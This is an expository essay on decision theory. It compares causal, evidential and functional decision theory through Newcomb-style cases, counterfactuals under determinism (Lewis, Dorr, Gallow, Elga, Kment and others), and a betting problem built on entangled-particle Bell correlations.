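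*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill 2019) objects to this reasoning with an example. A chooser must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her to death, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion times put the bomb in the left box because he expected her to take the right one. Functional decision theory recommends taking the left box. Its defenders answer that a policy of doing so saves $100 in all but one case in a trillion trillion. That is a good reason to adopt the policy beforehand, but a poor one for taking the left box once she can see the bomb.

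### The copy light-years away

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks the best argument against CDT needs no predictor. His chooser is a deterministic computer program, so the argument doesn't depend on whether physics is deterministic. Someone copies the program exactly and puts the two copies in matching simulated rooms, so far apart that no signal could pass between them before both have acted. Each has a whiteboard and receives the same inputs, so both write the same thing. Offering them $10 million to make the boards differ would change nothing, because both would think of the same tricks at the same moment.

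Each copy may send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000 for itself, and each cares only about its own money. The payoffs match Newcomb's table, with the other copy's choice in place of the prediction. CDT recommends taking the $1,000. Suppose the chooser is 99% confident that its copy will do so. Then

U(send) = 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

U(take) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

Carlsmith objects that $10,000 is the wrong amount to expect from sending. If this program sends the money, so does the other, and this program receives a million. CDT, which weighs only effects, makes the chooser compare two amounts, neither of which it should expect to receive. Neal's suggestion that a chooser might be the predictor's simulation doesn't help CDT here, because the chooser wants the money for itself whichever copy it is.

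A causal decision theorist can accept every fact in this story and still give Lewis's answer, that the chooser cannot influence the copy's choice and taking the $1,000 pays more either way. But the match between chooser and copy is more complete than in Newcomb's problem, which makes it hard to feel that the copy's act is independent of the chooser's, as the contents of a box seem to be.

Carlsmith extends the point to the past. Suppose someone stores a third copy of the program out of reach on Monday, and the program makes its choice on Friday. If someone later runs the stored copy with the same inputs, it will do whatever the program did. On Friday the program settled what its Monday state would lead to, without changing anything about Monday. Carlsmith compares this to Ahmed's bet on the past. He calls such power "acausal control" and finds it extremely strange.

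He still leans only weakly towards EDT over CDT, at least in theory, and a blackmail case that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss troubles him. A homeowner hears a rumour of termites that would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor who knows the truth sends her a letter in exactly two cases: she has no termites and will pay him $1,000 on receiving it, or she has termites and will not pay. Once the letter arrives, paying would prove that she has no termites, so EDT recommends paying. CDT and FDT recommend refusing, because paying does not affect whether she has termites.

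Carlsmith imagines the predictor trying this every day. If a house has termites on, say, one day in a hundred, someone disposed to pay will get a letter on the other 99 days, while someone disposed to refuse will get one only on the day with termites. Both have termites equally often, so all the payer gets for the money is more letters.

A person choosing a policy in advance would choose to refuse to pay. Carlsmith sees the appeal of always acting on the policy one would have chosen beforehand, but he doubts that anyone knows what this implies. The chooser has to set aside some of what she now knows, such as the contents of a transparent box, and it is unclear how much. Going back to what she believed as a child would bring back her childhood errors, and the right starting point may be a state of knowledge that nobody has ever had.

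### What "you" refers to

Soares replied to Carlsmith that the strangeness comes from using "you" for a single body. He thinks that if two exact copies are in matching rooms, there is no further fact about which of them is you, and the word refers to both until they observe something different. On this view, when you write on the board, you write in both rooms, and neither body moves the other's arm from a distance.

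Perfect copies of people are not available, so Soares distinguishes a whole person from the much smaller part of her that makes a particular decision. A predictor might be unable to foresee what she will draw on a whiteboard and still reason correctly about whether she will take one box. In that case, the procedure that she and the predictor share, rather than the whole person, governs both the choice and the prediction. Soares therefore denies that he personally can control the past. His procedure controls what comes after each place and time at which it runs, and some of these runs may come before his own choice, but neither he nor the procedure controls anything before the earliest run.

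Carlsmith found this coherent but expected to keep feeling that he could control something far away, because he identifies with his whole self. He and Soares agreed that they differed partly over how to use words. But Soares's limit on control is more than a matter of words, because it separates a prediction made yesterday from the state of the world before anyone existed.

### Genes, particles and laws

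Yudkowsky and Soares have stated what FDT recommends in one case close to Schmidt's dwarfs. Death keeps an appointment book in a deterministic world, and he predicts everyone perfectly by observing the world's past state in detail. He tells a woman in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay, or flee to Aleppo at a cost of $1,000, and she values survival at $1,000,000. Yudkowsky and Soares say that she should stay, because Death's book depends on an accurate prediction of her procedure, so she will die in either city and may as well save the $1,000.

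CDT gives her no stable advice, since whichever city she expects to choose, the other looks safer. Under Joyce's proposal, she settles at a 50.05% probability of staying, where the two cities look equally good. She then acts as if she had about an even chance of living, so she declines to pay $1 for a truly random coin that would actually give her that chance. Yudkowsky and Soares call this "wildly irrational".

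The dwarfs calculate a player's choice from a past state of her particles. If that counts as modelling her procedure, FDT implies that she should leave the £1,000, though "Functional Decision Theory" does not discuss the dwarfs.

On genes, they have stated a view only about the lesion that produces a desire to smoke. They think this case is so confused that philosophers should drop it, partly because it requires the smoker to be ignorant of her own desires. Neal reads the theory as they do, and adds that if somebody else ran the same function, the change in that person's behaviour would not matter to the smoker. The theory should give the same answer in his own version, where the lesion promotes CDT reasoning, because a lesion that influences which procedure a person runs still does not calculate that procedure's output.

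Predictors who rely on signs such as nationality are more awkward for FDT. MacAskill supposes that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, and that a predictor looks only at nationality. This predictor does nothing like running the chooser's decision procedure, so on the most natural interpretation FDT recommends taking both boxes. The same should hold if the predictor reads a gene or uses Neal's questionnaire on height and philosophy courses. MacAskill thinks this removes the motivation for FDT, since the intuition for taking one box never depended on how the predictor makes the prediction. A defender of FDT can accept the result, as Price does for similar predictors.

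*Dissolving confusion around functional decision theory* proposes a test that makes the division clearer. By this test, an event depends on a choice if the correlation between them would persist when someone selects the code that the chooser runs. If a Scot were given a procedure that takes both boxes, the predictor would still expect her to take one, so the prediction does not depend on her choice. If one of the dwarfs' players were given that procedure before they measured her, they would predict correctly, so their prediction does depend on her choice. Price's test of random assignment is similar, but it randomises the act instead of varying the procedure. A predictor who models only the chooser's reasoning could not foresee a coin toss, so the correlation would fail Price's test but pass this one. In that case, Price would take both boxes and FDT would take one.

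A single particle is like the lesion in that it can influence her decision procedure without running it. If the position of one ion in her brain yesterday helped determine today's choice, FDT should agree with CDT about any bet on where the ion was. A measurement result on a distant entangled particle is not a run of her procedure either. But a predictor could measure one ion, then a thousand, then every particle in her brain. MacAskill objects that somewhere along such a series FDT must switch abruptly from taking two boxes to taking one, though nothing important has changed at that step. Yudkowsky and Soares allow dependence to weaken as a model gets worse, which might smooth the change, but they give no measure of how much a crude model depends on the procedure.

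Suzie's bet on the past is harder, and we again have to infer what FDT implies about it. Nothing in 10 million BC ran or modelled her procedure, so by Soares's rule she has no control over what the world was like then. But P is about what that ancient state leads to under the actual laws, and it leads to her action through her brain running her procedure. If the procedure yielded "raise" instead of "lower", the same state and laws would lead to a raised hand, and P would be false. On this reading, FDT recommends Bet 2.

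Now suppose Billy's slip lists, particle by particle, every ancient state that in fact leads to a lowered hand, and the bet is on whether one of those states was real. This proposition is true in exactly the same circumstances as P. If Suzie holds the ancient state fixed while she imagines a different output, then whether that state is on the list also stays fixed, and FDT recommends Bet 1. Yudkowsky and Soares ask a chooser to respect the laws of nature and mathematics in all other ways when she imagines her procedure behaving differently. This does not settle whether Suzie should keep the ancient state fixed, or keep the facts about what each state leads to and let the past vary.

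### If the procedure had given a different output

Her difficulty is an instance of the main objection to FDT. If a function returns "lower" for a given input, it does so of mathematical necessity, so supposing that it returns "raise" is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is 3159. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible supposition a counterpossible. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of counterpossibles, and call this the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. In their worked examples, they themselves supply a diagram of what depends on the procedure. They say that how a chooser could discover that diagram for herself is perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. Levinstein and Soares (2020) concede in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a later statement of FDT, that the theory needs a better account of counterpossibles to succeed.

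Schwarz, who refereed the 2017 paper for a journal, explains the problem in *On Functional Decision Theory*. In a proof by contradiction, mathematicians accept whatever follows from a false supposition, including absurdities. By that standard, if FDT recommended two boxes, the closed box would be empty and would also contain a million. He also doubts that a chooser's degrees of confidence would still obey the laws of probability after she supposed something impossible. MacAskill raises a more basic question, whether there is any fact about which procedure a physical system runs. A foreign calculator might show a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. It could be computing a different function or the same one in a different notation, and he thinks no physical fact determines which.

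Yudkowsky and Soares call the problem of counterpossibles "technical rather than philosophical". Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if a conjecture were false, even when its falsehood would be a contradiction. A chooser only needs to judge how a predictor's forecast would vary with her decision, which people already do tolerably well. Yudkowsky and Soares add that CDT fares no better in a deterministic world, where using it also requires her to imagine acts that cannot happen.

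The comparison with CDT is only partly fair. Lewis's small miracle breaks the laws of nature, but the world in which it happens is consistent, and Lewis gave rules for finding that world. FDT has no such rules. The appeal to mathematicians also works better for someone who does not yet know what her procedure will output than for someone who has worked it out.

Kocurek, who accepts CDT, thinks the objection can be met. Few people know which function describes their decision-making, so they can read "if my procedure output one box" as "if I had a procedure that output one box", which supposes nothing impossible. Schwarz had suggested something similar. Kocurek argues that this reading still yields one box in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the lesion case. Counterpossibles are needed only for a chooser who is certain which function she runs, such as a program that can read its own code. For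 such a chooser, he proposes treating the impossible supposition as a change in the meaning of the words that state it, which keeps her probabilities consistent. Logicians are still working on these conditionals, as the title of *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026) indicates.

Kocurek's easier reading has a drawback in Suzie's case. It agrees with the other reading about the predictor but not about the law of nature. If Suzie had had a different procedure yesterday, a predictor who studied her then would have found it, so the million varies with her procedure. But the usual account of counterfactuals would place the change in her procedure within her lifetime and leave the state of the world in 10 million BC as it was. P concerns what follows from that state under the actual laws, so its truth value would stay the same, and FDT would recommend Bet 1.

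## Whether the past and the laws can both be held fixed

What Suzie should do depends on what would have been different if she had moved her hand the other way. Most people would say that her movement affects neither the state of the world in 10 million BC nor the laws of nature. But if determinism is true, that state and those laws together entail the movement she actually makes. Anyone who imagines her moving the other way must then also imagine a different past state or different laws, even though her choice seems to affect neither.

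Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, presents the difficulty as four plausible claims about a person who has made some choice in a deterministic world:

1. If she had chosen differently, nothing would have broken the laws of nature.
2. If she had chosen differently, the universe would still have begun in the same state.
3. If she had chosen differently, something that is actually true would have been false.
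4. If two things would have been true had she chosen differently, anything that follows from them together would have been true as well.

These claims cannot all be true. If the laws would still have held and the universe would still have begun in the same state had she chosen differently, then everything that follows from those two facts would also have been true. Under determinism, that includes everything that ever happens, even the choice she actually made. If nothing would have been different had she chosen otherwise, every act would be as good as every other. The usual theories of counterfactuals accept that whatever follows from what would have been true would also have been true, so they have to let either the laws or the past vary.

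### A small miracle or a different past

Lewis let the laws vary, but only by the small miracle just before Suzie's different movement. He accepted this breach because it preserves almost all of history. Gallow finds the result hard to believe. He says that our best theories of fundamental physics would not have been false if a reader had put his paper down instead of finishing it.

Cian Dorr, in *Against Counterfactual Miracles* (2016), lets the past vary. On his view, if Suzie had moved her hand the other way, the laws would still have held without exception, but the world would have been slightly different at every earlier time, back to its first moment. The differences could be confined to the exact arrangement of atoms, so nothing in the history books would change. Williamson and Sandgren, in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (2021), report Dorr's defence that it is less absurd to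 say these details would have been different than to say the laws would have been, because people spend their lives trying to discover the laws, while hardly anyone tries to discover the exact structure of the universe at some past time. They reply that it still counts against his view that the early universe would have been different if someone had dropped a cup.

### Betting on the laws

Ahmed's 2013 paper *Causal Decision Theory: A Counterexample* uses Lewis's miracles to argue against CDT. In Williamson and Sandgren's version, a scientist is finishing a paper on a system of deterministic laws, L. Her evidence makes her 99% confident that L is true. In the conclusion she must either endorse L or deny it. All she cares about is being right, so obviously she should endorse it.

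Suppose she thinks she is equally likely to do either, and that if L is false it would be false whatever she wrote. On Lewis's account, her possibilities are these:

| | Probability | If she were to endorse L | If she were to deny L |
|---|---|---|---|
| L is true and she endorses it | 49.5% | right | right |
| L is true and she denies it | 49.5% | wrong | wrong |
| L is false | 1% | wrong | right |

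In the top row L is true, yet she would have been right to deny it. L and the past determine that she endorses L, so she could have denied it only if a miracle had occurred, and then L would have been false. By the same reasoning, she is wrong in the second row whether she endorses L or denies it. If q is her probability that she will endorse L, endorsing it has a 0.99q chance of being right and denying it has a 0.99q + 0.01 chance, or 49.5% and 50.5% when q is 0.5. So according to CDT she should deny L whatever she expects herself to do, even though she is nearly certain that L is true.

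This is more damaging than Suzie's bets in one respect. The scientist only has to write down what she believes. She has no strange desires, and nobody has to check what state the particles were in in 10 million BC.

Dorr's account gives the right answer here. L stays true or false whatever she writes, so endorsing it has a 99% chance of being right. But Williamson and Sandgren change what her paper is about. The scientist now believes in determinism and is almost sure, on good evidence, that the universe was once in a particular exact state. If she was always going to endorse this claim, then on Dorr's account the past would have been different had she denied it, so her denial would have been true. The table comes out as before, with the claim about the past in place of L. Ordinary speakers can tolerate small differences in the distant past, but that doesn't help, because on Dorr's account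 she should still bet against something she firmly believes.

### Elga's proof

Elga proves that no account of counterfactuals will let CDT handle both kinds of bet, provided the theory has a certain general form. In a theory of this form, the value of an act is the average of how good its possible results would be, weighted by their probability on the supposition that the chooser performs the act. These weights must obey the laws of probability, and the act itself must have probability 1. EDT has this form, as do Gibbard and Harper's version of CDT and Lewis's.

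Elga uses two cases in which a chooser thinks it more likely than not that a deterministic theory D is true without exception. She is certain that raising her hand would affect neither D nor the distant past. In the first case, she raises her hand to endorse D or keeps it down to deny D, and she cares only about the truth. The second is the case with Newcomb's payoffs described earlier. Let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with D, entails that she raises her hand. She greatly wants H to be true and slightly prefers to keep her hand down.

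A causalist thinks she should raise her hand in the first case, because she believes D. In the second case, he thinks she should keep it down, for the same reason he would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

Elga works with six probabilities, but two are enough to show the conflict. Let r be the probability of D on the supposition that she raises her hand, and k its probability on the supposition that she keeps it down. In the first case, raising her hand is better only if D is more probable when she supposes she endorses it than not-D is when she supposes she denies it:

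r > 1 − k, so r + k > 1

In the second case, if she raises her hand and D is true, H must be true, so on the supposition that she raises it the probability of H is at least r. If she keeps it down and D is true, H must be false, so on that supposition the probability of H is at most 1 − k. The causalist wants her to keep her hand down however slight her preference for doing so, which is possible only if supposing that she raises it makes H no more probable. Then

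r ≤ 1 − k, so r + k ≤ 1

No values of r and k satisfy both conditions. With the scientist's figures, r and k are each 0.495 on Lewis's account. They total 0.99, so his account gives the causalist's answer only in the second case. On Dorr's account they are each 0.99 and total 1.98, so his account gives the causalist's answer only in the first case. EDT also gives a total of 1.98 if the act is no evidence about D.

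The proof also shows why a chooser cannot hold both facts fixed while she supposes each act in turn. If D stays at 99% under both suppositions, H must be at least 99% probable when she supposes her hand is up and at most 1% probable when she supposes it is down, no matter how sure she is that she cannot influence what happened in 1900.

One could give up the verdict in the first case by saying that people do influence the laws. Adam Bales has some sympathy with this response on the view that laws merely summarise what happens, since every act is part of what happens. Evidentialists willingly give up the verdict in the second case. One could also look for a theory of another form, such as Ralph Wedgwood's benchmark theory, which gives both of the causalist's verdicts but faces apparent counterexamples elsewhere. Elga, himself a causal decision theorist, finds all three assumptions attractive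 and does not say which to give up.

### Ignoring outcomes that would break the laws

Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, begin with a woman called Simone, who is certain of determinism and 99% confident of some proposition about the past. If she bets on it and it is true, she wins a car worth $10,000. If it is false, she loses $10. She also knows that, if it is true, the past and the laws determine that she will not bet. CDT values the bet at

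0.99 × $10,000 − 0.01 × $10 = $9,899.90

But she can win only by breaking the laws of nature, so all the bet can actually do is cost her $10.

Under their remedy, Selective Causal Decision Theory, the chooser first strikes out any combination of an act and a state that she is certain would break the actual laws. Next, for each act, she rescales her credences over the remaining states so that they add up to 1. Then she calculates each act's expected value as CDT does. For Simone, betting is worth −$10 and refusing is worth nothing. For Suzie, Bet 1 is worth −$1 and Bet 2 is worth $1, the same values that EDT gives. In the ordinary Newcomb problem, the chooser has no reason to think that proving the predictor wrong would break a law, so she strikes out nothing and the theory recommends taking both boxes.

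Ahmed argues that any theory that deserves to be called "causal" must give some weight to the outcomes that Sandgren and Williamson's theory discards. They reply that they discard these outcomes because aiming to break the laws is futile, not because the act would be bad news. In Suzie's case this distinction doesn't change the numbers, but in Newcomb's problem it does, because one-boxing is still good news there and their theory ignores that.

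They also use the method against Joyce's view that a determined chooser has no decision to make. In one of their examples, a person has three acts, and each state rules out exactly one of them. The first act pays 100 in the state that rules it out and nothing in the others. Each of the other two acts pays 10 in both states that allow it. Every state leaves her a real choice between two acts, so Joyce cannot easily dismiss the case as one without a decision. Yet if she is confident enough that she is in the state that rules out the first act, CDT recommends that act because its expected value includes the 100 she can't get. Under the selective theory, the first act is worth zero and the others are worth 10.

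It is unclear how sure the chooser must be that an outcome would break the laws before she can exclude it. If she must be certain, then someone who is 99% sure should treat Suzie's bets as a Newcomb problem and take Bet 1, so losing one percentage point of confidence reverses the advice. A lower threshold, such as 99%, only moves the reversal to another arbitrary point. Sandgren and Williamson also consider excluding any outcome she knows would break the laws, but they do not choose between these options.

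The selective theory does not help the scientist. She is unsure whether L is true and has no idea what it predicts she will write, so she cannot identify any outcome to exclude.

### Keeping the laws in an impossible world

For the scientist, Williamson and Sandgren offer two further repairs. The first borrows from Daniel Nolan, who lets counterfactuals describe impossible worlds. On this view, the closest world in which she denies L has the same past and laws as ours, even though these jointly rule out her denying it. Apart from this clash, that world should be as much like a possible world as it can be, so that it does not contain every other contradiction too. If L is true, it would then still be true if she denied it, and endorsing it has a 99% chance of being right. Elga's proof no longer applies, because it assumes that D cannot be true when her hand and the state of the world in 1900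 conflict.

Schwarz, who proposed something similar on his blog in 2014, worried about how to value an inconsistent outcome. A chooser can easily value being right about L, but how she should value an impossible world is less clear if she cares about many of the things that are true in it.

The second repair uses only possible worlds, but interprets the bet differently. A scientist who endorses L presumably means that this world obeys it. Had she denied L, a miracle would have occurred in some other world, but this world would still have obeyed L. The bet therefore depends on a fact that a miracle elsewhere cannot change. Williamson and Sandgren say that if the bet is instead about whatever world she would have ended up in, it is not a genuine decision, because the states she is betting on would vary with her act. This reply is a weak point in the second repair, since she could apparently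 still write either conclusion.

Neither repair is enough alone. Suppose a physicist tells the scientist that L, if true, determines that she will deny L. Her credence in L has not changed, so the repaired CDT still recommends endorsing L, even though her endorsement could now be correct only if she broke the laws. Suzie's bet raises the same problem, because Ahmed already worded P in terms of the actual laws. Williamson and Sandgren therefore combine either repair with the selective theory, which excludes the success that would break the laws. The complete view handles both of Ahmed's cases, but it uses separate devices for the laws and the impossible winnings.

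### Neither a miracle nor a changed past

Gallow accepts that if someone had chosen differently, nothing would have broken the laws. He also accepts that the universe would have begun in the same state. But he rejects the principle that whatever follows from these two claims together would also have been true.

His counterfactuals come from causal models, which consist of variables and the causal influences among them. To find out what would have happened if a person had chosen differently, one changes her choice in the model and holds fixed everything her choice doesn't influence. One correct model contains her choice and whether a miracle occurs. Her choice doesn't influence miracles, so there would still have been none. Another correct model contains her choice and the initial state of the universe, which would have been the same because her choice doesn't influence it either. But no correct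 model contains all three variables, because the variables in a model must be free to take any combination of values, and determinism rules out some combinations of these three.

There is an independent reason for this restriction. For example, a die wins a prize by landing on 5, which is both high and odd. If a model could treat "high" and "odd" as separate causes of the win, it would imply either that the die would still have landed odd if it had not landed high, or that it would still have landed high if it had not landed odd, and neither claim sounds true.

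On this account, Elga's chooser can hold D fixed in the first case and H fixed in the second, and give the causalist's answer to both. But the account doesn't help Suzie, because it also holds the ancient state of the world fixed, so Bet 1 still ranks higher.

Gallow tests the different accounts with a single payoff table. The chooser is certain that the laws are deterministic, that nothing ever breaks them, and that the universe began in a particular state c, but she does not know what this makes her do. She bets on a proposition of which she is certain:

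| | The proposition is true | The proposition is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | $10 | $0 |
| Bet B | $1 | $11 |

Let the proposition be that nothing ever breaks the laws, and let q be her probability that she takes Bet A. On Lewis's account, the act she does not take would have required a miracle. If she takes Bet A she gets $10, but Bet B would have paid $11. If she takes Bet B she gets $1, but Bet A would have paid nothing. So

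U(Bet A) = 10q + 0 × (1 − q) = 10q

U(Bet B) = 11q + 1 × (1 − q) = 10q + 1

CDT therefore recommends Bet B by a dollar, although she is certain that Bet A pays $10 and Bet B pays $1. On Dorr's account the same sums apply when the proposition is that the universe began in state c. The two accounts exchange their good and bad answers, and a third bet, on the conjunction of both propositions, separates the others:

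| What would have been different, or what the chooser ignores | Bet on the laws | Bet on the initial state | Bet on both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small miracle | Bet B | Bet A | Bet B |
| A slightly different past | Bet A | Bet B | Bet B |
| Neither, by separate causal models | Bet A | Bet A | no answer |
| A small miracle, but ignoring outcomes sure to break the laws | Bet A | Bet A | Bet A |

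The fourth row applies the selective theory to these bets. Because she is certain of state c, she could win $11 on the conjunction only by breaking the laws, so she excludes that prize.

Gallow has no answer about the third bet because evaluating it requires the model that he excludes. He defends this by doubting that the conjunction is beyond her control, even if each half of it is. For example, you cannot choose to make an untossed coin land heads, and you cannot choose to make it land tails, but you can make it land one way or the other by tossing it. So the fact that it doesn't land heads and the fact that it doesn't land tails can each be outside your control when their conjunction is not. He concludes that it is unclear which bet is objectively better, and that CDT will recommend whichever one is.

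The coin example shows that the general principle fails, but not that it fails for the laws and the past. The chooser is also certain that the conjunction is true. She knows she will be $10 richer if she takes Bet A and $1 richer if she takes Bet B, so it is hard to accept that a theory of rational choice may leave the matter open.

### Dividing the cases by whether the past determines the act

Kment would choose Bet A in all three bets. He thinks a chooser should hold fixed every fact that her decision does not affect, including the laws and the past. If these facts rule out an act, there are no worlds left in which to evaluate it, so he says she should assess each act on the assumption that the laws and the past allow it.

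If the chooser is certain that the past and the laws determine what she does, assuming that they allow an act amounts to assuming that she performs it, and the calculation is the same as EDT's. If she is certain that they leave both acts open, the calculation is the same as CDT's. Otherwise, the act's value is an average of its EDT and CDT values, weighted by the probability that the act is determined, given that the past and the laws allow it.

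His rule disagrees with the selective theory about a bet that involves a coin. Suzie is certain of determinism, and P is again the proposition that the past determines that she lowers her hand. A biased coin, which lands tails 60% of the time, was tossed yesterday. Raising her hand wins $1 if P is true or the coin landed heads. Lowering it wins $1 if P is true and the coin landed tails. Suppose that she thinks P is 50% likely:

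| | P true, heads (20%) | P true, tails (30%) | P false, heads (20%) | P false, tails (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise | $1 | $1 | $1 | $0 |
| Lower | $0 | $1 | $0 | $0 |

Under CDT, raising her hand is worth 70 cents and lowering it is worth 30. Kment evaluates raising it using only the two columns where P is false, because the past rules out raising it when P is true. This makes raising it worth 20/50 of a dollar, or 40 cents. He evaluates lowering it using only the columns where P is true, which makes it worth 30/50, or 60 cents. He is surely right that she should lower her hand, because if she raises it she can win only if the coin lands heads, and tails is more likely.

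Kment argues that the selective theory agrees with CDT here, because each act could lawfully win or lawfully lose, so neither outcome is excluded. The formula in Sandgren and Williamson's paper gives slightly different numbers because it follows Lewis in grouping states by what each act would pay, which makes both heads columns one state. With raising excluded in the second column and lowering in the fourth, raising is worth 40/70 of a dollar (about 57 cents) and lowering 30/70 (about 43 cents), so the recommendation is still to raise. Sandgren and Williamson could reach Kment's answer by treating all four columns as separate states, but the states would then have to specify what the past determines as well as what each act would pay.

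Kment's rule has awkward results of its own. In one example, a random process has settled which of three messages about L is true:

| Probability | Message |
|---|---|
| 60% | L is true, and determines that she denies it |
| 10% | L is true, and determines that she endorses it |
| 30% | L is false, and nothing determines what she does |

She is 70% confident of L. But she can endorse L only if the second or third message is true, and given that one of them is, the probability of L is 10/40, or 25%. She can deny L only if the first or third is true, and given that one of them is, the probability that L is false is 30/90, or 33%. So she should deny L. Kment thinks this plausible on reflection, because she should not count on a success that the laws probably forbid. EDT instead recommends endorsing L. On Kment's figures the act is no evidence about L, so under EDT endorsing has a 70% chance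 of being right.

In Newcomb's problem, a small doubt about indeterminism has a large effect. Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate, and the chooser starts out thinking that each act is equally likely and that the box is equally likely to be full or empty, whether or not determinism is true. If she is certain that nothing determines her choice, taking both boxes is better by $1,000. If she is certain that something does, taking one box is better by $979,000. Let w be the weight on the second possibility. One box comes out ahead when

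979,000w > 1,000(1 − w)

which holds once w exceeds about 0.1%. Because Kment assesses each act on the assumption that it is possible, this corresponds to about a 0.2% confidence that the past and the laws determine her choice. Hardly anyone who has thought about physics is as sure as that of indeterminism. His rule preserves the case for two boxes in principle, but with these prizes it would send almost everybody home with one.

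The values of her acts also jump suddenly when she becomes certain that the past determines her choice. Suppose she becomes steadily more confident that the past all but settles it, giving one of her acts a chance of 99%, then 99.9%, then 99.99%. As long as some chance remains, taking both boxes is worth $501,000 and taking one is worth $500,000. When she becomes certain that nothing is left to chance, taking both is worth $11,000 and taking one is worth $990,000. Kment explains that until then both acts are possible whatever is in the box, whereas now an act is possible only if she is going to perform it, so its possibility is excellent evidence about the prediction. Even so, it is strange that so much should depend on the difference between a 99.99% chance and certainty, since she could not notice that difference while deliberating.

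### Letting the answer vary with the decision

Elga's proof compares two problems and assumes that the chooser evaluates her acts with the same credences in both. Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, rejects this assumption, though she grants that the chooser starts both problems with the same credences. She treats the laws as a predictor whose forecasts are always right. As in the story of Death's appointment book, a person who begins to favour an act becomes more confident that she will perform it, and so more confident that the predictor foresaw it. The prizes in Elga's two problems differ, so the chooser may come to favour different acts in them, and her credences may have changed by the time she calculates how good each act would be.

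Fusco admits that this departs from the usual separation between what a person believes and what she values, since merely hearing about a prize can now change that person's view of the past. Fusco thinks the exception is modest, and many causal decision theorists already make it for Death's book.

A change in credences alone would not rescue Lewis's account, however. On that account, denying D is at least as good as endorsing it, whatever the chooser expects to do. Dorr's account has the matching problem in the second case, as long as the chooser thinks D more likely than not. So different credences can produce both of the causalist's verdicts only if they also affect how she supposes an act, so that she holds D fixed in one problem and H fixed in the other.

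A more direct approach is to let context determine what stays fixed, as people do in ordinary speech. In Gallow's example, someone on a high roof can truly say that if she jumped she would die, holding fixed that there is no net below. She can also truly say that if she jumped there would be a net, holding fixed that she doesn't want to die. Calum McNamara's *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* defends a version of CDT that uses this flexibility. On this view, in Elga's cases, a person betting on the laws should hold the laws fixed and let the past vary, while a person who cares about the state of the world in 1900 should hold that state fixed and allow a miracle.

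Elga thinks the general idea worth exploring but asks for a rule to determine which facts stay fixed in which decision. Without one, a causalist could hold fixed whichever facts give the answer he wants. The obvious rule, holding fixed whatever the prizes depend on, fails when they depend on both D and H. Suppose the chooser wins one prize if she endorses D correctly and another if H is true, and she would slightly prefer to keep her hand down. She is deciding about a single act, raising her hand, and no one way of supposing that she does it holds both D and H fixed.

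## Whether entangled particles create a conflict between the theories

Suzie's bets require her to believe in determinism, and nobody can check the state of the world in 10 million BC. Bets on entangled particles avoid both difficulties. A laboratory can run them thousands of times and show each result on a display. Several writers have therefore looked to quantum physics for a Newcomb problem that a person could really face.

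### Two receivers with three settings

The experiment descends from a 1935 thought experiment by Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen, whose initials give the "EPR correlations" their name. In 1981 the physicist David Mermin described a later version, due to David Bohm, as a simple device. As Schwarz explains in *Betting on collapse (EDC, ch.6)*, a source emits two entangled particles, one towards receiver A and the other towards receiver B. Each receiver contains a magnet, which a switch turns to one of three directions. Receiver A shows "yes" if the particle's spin lies along the magnetic field and "no" if it lies the other way. The two spins always come out opposite when the magnets point the same way, so receiver B has the labels reversed to make the readings match.

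| Settings | Readings match | Readings differ |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 100% | 0% |
| Different | 25% | 75% |

Each receiver on its own shows "yes" half the time, whatever the settings. A person at A therefore cannot learn from her readings how B is set, and nobody can use the particles to send a message.

The percentages depend on the angle θ between the two magnets. Quantum theory gives the probability of a match as cos²(θ/2), which is 1 when the magnets point the same way. If the three directions are 120° apart, the probability for any two different settings is cos² 60°, or 1/4.

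### Lists of instructions

The matches at equal settings look easy to explain. Perhaps each particle leaves the source with an instruction for every setting, such as "yes" at 1, "yes" at 2 and "no" at 3, or YYN for short, and its partner carries the same list. Such instructions would be hidden variables, properties absent from the standard quantum description that fix how measurements turn out. There are eight possible lists:

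| List | Settings 1 and 2 | Settings 1 and 3 | Settings 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YYY or NNN | match | match | match |
| YYN or NNY | match | differ | differ |
| YNY or NYN | differ | match | differ |
| NYY or YNN | differ | differ | match |

Every row contains at least one match. Let p₁₂ be the probability that the particles carry a list with equal instructions for settings 1 and 2, and define p₁₃ and p₂₃ in the same way. Then

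p₁₂ + p₁₃ + p₂₃ ≥ 1

If the lists are independent of the settings, the readings must therefore match at least a third of the time on average over the three pairs of different settings. They actually match only a quarter of the time for each pair. John Bell proved the first theorem of this kind in 1964, and physicists call such limits Bell inequalities.

Early tests of Bell inequalities left loopholes. In some tests, the detectors missed so many particles that the ones they caught might have been an unrepresentative sample, and in others a signal had time to pass from one side to the other. Koberinski and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment in which Marissa Giustina and her collaborators closed both loopholes at once and found that entangled photons still violated a related inequality.

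The proof assumes that the lists are independent of the settings. Each run tests only one pair of settings, so the matches could fall to 25% for every pair if the source sent out fewer YYN and NNY lists when the settings were going to be 1 and 2, and adjusted similarly for the other pairs. Superdeterminists think something like this happens, and *The Last Loophole in Bell's Theorem?* (2024) examines their view as the gap that remains after the experiments that earned the 2022 Nobel Prize in Physics.

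### A bet that the readings will differ

A chooser might believe in lists of this kind and accept that they are correlated with the settings, but deny that her choice of settings affects them. The list is then a hidden factor. She can set the receivers to 1 and 2 and pay 70 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the readings differ.

EDT uses the probability of different readings given those settings, which is 75%:

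0.75 × $1 − $0.70 = $0.05

For CDT, she must keep the same credences about the lists whichever settings she considers. If those credences treat the three pairs of settings alike, each pair has at least a one-third chance of a match, so the readings would differ with a probability of at most two thirds:

2/3 × $1 − $0.70 ≈ −$0.03

CDT therefore recommends declining a bet that earns people five cents a time on average.

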